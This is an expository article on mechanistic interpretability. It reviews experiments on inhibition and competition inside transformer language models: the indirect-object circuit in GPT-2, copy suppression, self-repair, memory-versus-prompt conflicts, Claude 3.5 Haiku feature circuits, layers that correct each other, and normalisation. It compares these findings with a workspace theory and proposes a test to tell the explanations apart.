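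Ablation removes a component's contribution and measures how the model's output changes. The simplest way is to set the component's output to zero, but later components may rely on its usual average, so researchers often substitute the average over similar inputs or the output from a randomly chosen input. Activation patching replaces the component's output with its output from a specific other input. Suppose a model reads a sentence about Mary and then the same sentence about Anna. If copying one head's output from the second run into the first makes the model answer "Anna", that head carries the name. Path patching changes only what certain later components receive from the head. Researchers use these methods to identify circuits, which are sets of components that together do a task.

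### Picking the right name

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other. In one example, Mary and John go to a store, and the text breaks off after "John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary". Over 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the right name a higher probability than the other name 99.3% of the time. Its average lead in score was 3.56, which makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". (*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model, so the figure depends on the prompts or the scoring.)

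Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to 26 attention heads, which work in three main steps:

1. At the second "John", some heads detect that the name has occurred before.
2. Four inhibition heads carry this information to the last position, where it changes the queries of later heads so that they attend less to "John".
3. Three name mover heads attend mostly to "Mary" and copy the name to the output.

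When the researchers replaced the inhibition heads' signal with one from sentences about three unrelated people, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". The signal encodes both the repeated name and its position, and the position matters more. Since attention weights sum to one, weight that "John" loses can go to "Mary".

The inhibition depends on repetition, not on which name is more strongly represented. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence that repeated the right name, such as "Mary had a good day", the model preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.4% when they added an extra mention of John instead. The circuit by itself retained 87% of the average lead, but it is incomplete, because removing certain sets of heads affected it and the full model very differently.

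### Suppressing a word because the model predicts it

Two of the 26 heads lower the score of the right name. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) examined one of them, head 10.7 (head 7 in layer 10, counting from zero), on ordinary web text. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" because the word is already in the text. Head 10.7 attends to "love" and writes a vector that lowers that word's score, which makes "war" more probable.

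This behaviour, copy suppression, explains most of what the head does. In the model's vocabulary, 84.7% of tokens are among the ten that the head suppresses most when it attends to them. When McDougall and colleagues removed everything the head does except copy suppression, the head kept 76.9% of its direct effect on the model's predictions. They found similar heads in GPT-2 Medium and weaker examples in the Pythia models.

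In the 1998 workspace model, the leading content strengthens itself and inhibits its rivals. Copy suppression does almost the reverse, because the head works against a word that earlier layers already predict strongly. "War" becomes more likely as a result, but it does not trigger the suppression. The head acts more like a thermostat than a competitor, and one possible benefit is better-calibrated confidence. Removing the head's direct effect changed the model from slightly overconfident to underconfident.

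### Removing the leader

In the name task, removing the winner brought back the same content, whereas competition for a stage should let a different content in. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers, the correct name's average lead fell by only 5%, because other heads began to copy it. McDougall and colleagues found that the two negative heads accounted for 39% of this self-repair. With the name movers gone, the prediction was weaker, so the negative heads suppressed it less.

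In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found self-repair in a language model with seven billion parameters. They gave it 1,209 prompts that asked for facts and ablated its layers one at a time. After an ablation, a later attention layer could contribute more to the answer, or late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the leading answer's score, could lower it less. For ablations in the middle of the network, these responses restored about 70% of the lost score. Wang and colleagues had suggested that self-repair came from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network. McGrath and colleagues' model was trained without dropout, so self-repair doesn't require it.

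The backup heads attend less to a name when the name movers are already copying it, which is a kind of competition. But both groups of heads supply the same content, so this doesn't show that one piece of content excludes another. Self-repair also makes ablations harder to interpret. If removing a component has little effect, the component may be unimportant, or other components may have made up for it.

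### A stored fact against the prompt

When a prompt contradicts something the model learned in training, two possible answers compete. Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, used prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". A model can continue with "Google", copied from the prompt, or "Apple", recalled from training. In GPT-2 small, the recalled answer beat the copied one in only 4% of 10,000 prompts. In the much larger Pythia 6.9B, it did so in 30%.

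The stored fact wins mainly because the model suppresses the stated one. In GPT-2 small, heads 10.7 and 11.10 accounted for about 70% of the total suppression of the stated answer. These heads also lower the correct name's score in the other task. Both attend to "Google" and reduce its score, but do little to raise the score of "Apple".

Ortu and colleagues made each of these heads give five times as much attention weight to the stated answer. The stored fact then won in 50% of cases. In Pythia, changing three attention weights raised the stored fact's win rate from 30% to 50%. They changed the weights after the softmax, so no other position lost weight and the effect came only from stronger suppression.

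In GPT-2 small, the scores of both the winning and losing answers rose through the layers, from below 1 to around 15. Part of this rise may be common to many tokens, and only differences between scores affect the final probabilities. Even so, the pattern looks more like two answers competing until the end than like one suppressing the other early on.

Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, repeated the experiments and found that, without the false statement, GPT-2 small put the true answer first in only 5,179 of the 10,000 cases. In many of the others, there may have been no firmly stored fact to compete with the false statement. The main results for GPT-2 small and Pythia held after they removed the unsuitable prompts.

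In Llama 3.1 8B, however, the heads were much less specialised. One head strongly promoted the stated answer, while support for the stored fact was spread over several. When the prompt ended with a question ("What company developed iPhone?") instead of repeating the sentence, the score of the stated answer fell markedly. Over half of the original GPT-2 prompts were about vehicles or computers and electronics, and Dotsinski and colleagues found that editing the heads was ineffective for subjects that were rare in that set. The heads therefore seem to counteract one kind of copying, and they don't provide a general way of settling conflicts between memory and the prompt.

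### A default that recognition inhibits

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found inhibition that affects more than one word. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in 2024, by building an approximate copy of it from 30 million interpretable features. They traced how the features influence each other in the copy and tested the results by editing the original model. They say the method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

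Lindsey and colleagues asked the model which sport Michael Batkin plays. The name was unfamiliar to it, and it responded that it couldn't answer. A group of "can't answer" features is active by default whenever a user asks the assistant something. For Michael Jordan, features that represent known names and known answers inhibit this group, and the model answers "Basketball". When the researchers activated the known-answer features for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess.

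A similar thing can happen without editing. The model credited the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy with a paper he had not written. Several known-name and known-answer features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. Inhibiting them strongly enough made the "can't answer" features more active and produced a refusal.

This inhibition determines which of two kinds of reply the model gives, so it is broader than copy suppression. But the evidence mainly shows inhibition in one direction, whereas contents in the 1998 workspace model inhibit each other. Activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model refuse to answer about Jordan. The edits also had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity, which suggests that the circuit is only part of the mechanism.

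In another case, the prompt described a pregnant patient with high blood pressure and pain in the upper abdomen and asked which other symptom to check. The model had active features for both pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, and disease of the bile system. It suggested asking about visual disturbances, which fits pre-eclampsia. When the researchers inhibited the pre-eclampsia features, the features for other symptoms of pre-eclampsia switched off, and the model suggested asking about decreased appetite, which fits disease of the bile system.

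The next-strongest diagnosis, bile disease, therefore took over when pre-eclampsia was removed. This doesn't show that pre-eclampsia had been suppressing it, because the bile-disease features may have been just as active before the edit and only become the strongest influence left. The model can have features for competing alternatives active at the same time. For example, before the model wrote the second line of a rhyming couplet, features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active as possible last words.

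### Clearing the stream

Although layers can only add to the residual stream, a layer can remove a feature by adding the feature's negative. If f is the feature's direction, with length 1, and x is the stream, the layer adds:

−c × (x · f) × f

Here x · f is the reading for the feature. With c = 1, the layer removes the feature entirely, whatever its strength, and with c = 0.5 it removes half. The layer leaves the parts of x at right angles to f unchanged. In experiments by McGrath and colleagues, late feed-forward layers do something similar to the leading answer.

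In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that partial clearing is routine in many larger models. They used cosine similarity to compare the directions of the vectors that different layers add to the stream. Cosine similarity is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, the average for neighbouring layers was about −0.2. If both vectors are equally long, the second layer undoes about a fifth of what the first one wrote. Layers further apart didn't oppose each other on average. The other two families, GPT-2 and Phi, didn't show this pattern.

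Training produces this behaviour, which was absent from OLMo 7B after 5% of its training and had begun to appear by 21%. When Patrawala and colleagues doubled one layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly, and when they reduced the contribution, the opposition weakened.

The correction is also selective. The researchers took the fifty directions in which a layer had written most and calculated how the next layer would respond to slightly more content in each. The responses fell into two groups, one in which the next layer cancelled the addition almost completely and one in which it increased it by about half. These fifty directions covered only a little over 15% of what the layer wrote, so the rest may behave differently.

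Patrawala and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that one layer writes several candidate features and the next removes those that don't fit the context. For the digits "202" in "1,808,202", a layer might write "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might remove the wrong ones. If this is right, the removal helps determine what becomes widely available. Suppose layer 10 of the 32-layer example model writes a feature. If layer 11 cancels it, only layer 11 can use it; otherwise, layers 11 to 32 all can. Removing a feature this way is closer to controlling entry into a workspace than suppressing the next word is. But nothing yet shows that the surviving features cause the removal of the others, or that only a few survive. A layer could remove "thousand" because of the comma pattern and keep everything else.

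### Sharing a fixed length

Normalisation, the rescaling of the stream before a layer reads it, makes all its contents compete to some extent. McGrath and colleagues give the formula for a common version:

normalised x = G × x / √(mean of the squared entries of x)

G contains a learned constant for each dimension, which this example ignores. Suppose the stream holds only content A, with length 1, and normalisation rescales the stream to length 1. A layer then adds content B, which is as long as A and at a right angle to it. By Pythagoras, the stream's length becomes √2, or about 1.41. Normalisation divides everything by 1.41, so A's length falls to about 0.71 even though no component subtracted from it.

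The loss depends on how long the new content is compared with the whole stream:

| Length of new content relative to the stream | Remaining share of each old content |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.995 |
| 0.5 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.32 |

An ordinary addition to a stream that already holds many contents therefore weakens the others very little. Normalisation also can't change their relative strengths, because it scales everything down by the same factor. If A was twice as strong as C before B was added, it still is afterwards.

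The components that read the stream can turn this even loss into an uneven one. If a neuron has a threshold of 0.5 and reads one feature at 0.9 and another at 0.6, adding B reduces these readings to 0.64 and 0.42, and the neuron no longer detects the weaker one. Attention can magnify the loss as well. Suppose a head's query depends on A but not on B. Adding B shrinks the query to 0.71 of its length, and a lead of 10 in attention score becomes a lead of 7.1. With 1,000 positions, the leader's weight drops from 0.96 to 0.54. (Some models normalise the query again, which removes this effect.)

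Cancelling B restores A to its full share, so a network that removes contents it has finished using makes the remaining ones easier to read. Experiments on circuits can miss this kind of competition if they hold the scaling factor constant, as McGrath and colleagues did when they measured each layer's direct effect on the output.

### Local suppression and access for many uses

Competition is common in these circuits, but the suppression usually serves one purpose. When GPT-2 small completes the sentence about the drink, the inhibition heads keep "John" from becoming the next word. They can do this without making John unavailable for other uses, which would be a disadvantage because the next sentence might be about what John does. In a workspace, by contrast, content that lost the competition would be unavailable for report, reasoning and planning.

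The diagnosis case comes closest to a shared gate, because several symptom features depended on the pre-eclampsia features and switched off with them. But these features were all part of the same medical judgment. The "can't answer" default affects the whole reply, but it controls whether the model answers, not which facts it can use. The corrections between neighbouring layers could affect every later use of a piece of content, but Patrawala and colleagues measured directions in the residual stream and didn't trace what happened to particular pieces of content in different tasks.

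These experiments show little sign of all-or-none entry. When Lindsey and colleagues activated the known-answer features more strongly on a question about an obscure researcher's papers, the effect grew stronger. The correction between layers also grew roughly in proportion to the previous layer's contribution. An answer can still change abruptly from "Google" to "Apple", because one score only has to overtake the other by a small margin.

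None of the experiments measured scarcity by counting how many contents remained available at once. The two diagnoses and the two rhyming words show that more than one can be available, which is still compatible with a stage that holds about four items.

### Adding a rival without removing the leader

A different edit could distinguish one shared competition from several local ones. Lindsey and colleagues also gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". This activated features for Texas, and the model answered "Austin". When the researchers inhibited the Texas features and activated features for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". Because they made both changes, the result can't show whether the California features alone would have displaced the Texas features.

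An experimenter could leave Texas alone and strengthen California in small steps, using three versions of the task: naming the state, giving its capital, and deciding whether it has a Pacific coast. The possible explanations predict different results:

| Measurement | Shared competition | Separate suppression circuits | Normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas features | Drop suddenly at a certain strength of California | Drop only where a particular task suppresses them | Weaken smoothly |
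| The three answers | Change together | Change at different strengths | Need not change together |
| Effect of an equally long random vector | Little effect on Texas | Little effect on Texas | Weakens Texas as much as California does |

The experimenter would have to check that the Texas features themselves became inactive, because answers to tasks that read the same directions can change together even if California does not exclude Texas. The experimenter would also have to add California at several layers, since the next layer might cancel a single addition, and measure Texas both just after the edit and near the output, in case self-repair restored it.

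Dallas can't be in both Texas and California, so a model could learn to make the representations of the two states inhibit each other without having a stage of limited capacity. The experimenter should therefore repeat the test with something compatible with Texas but unrelated to it, such as a word the model plans to use as a rhyme. If the stage can hold only one of these at a time, strengthening the rhyme should also displace Texas.
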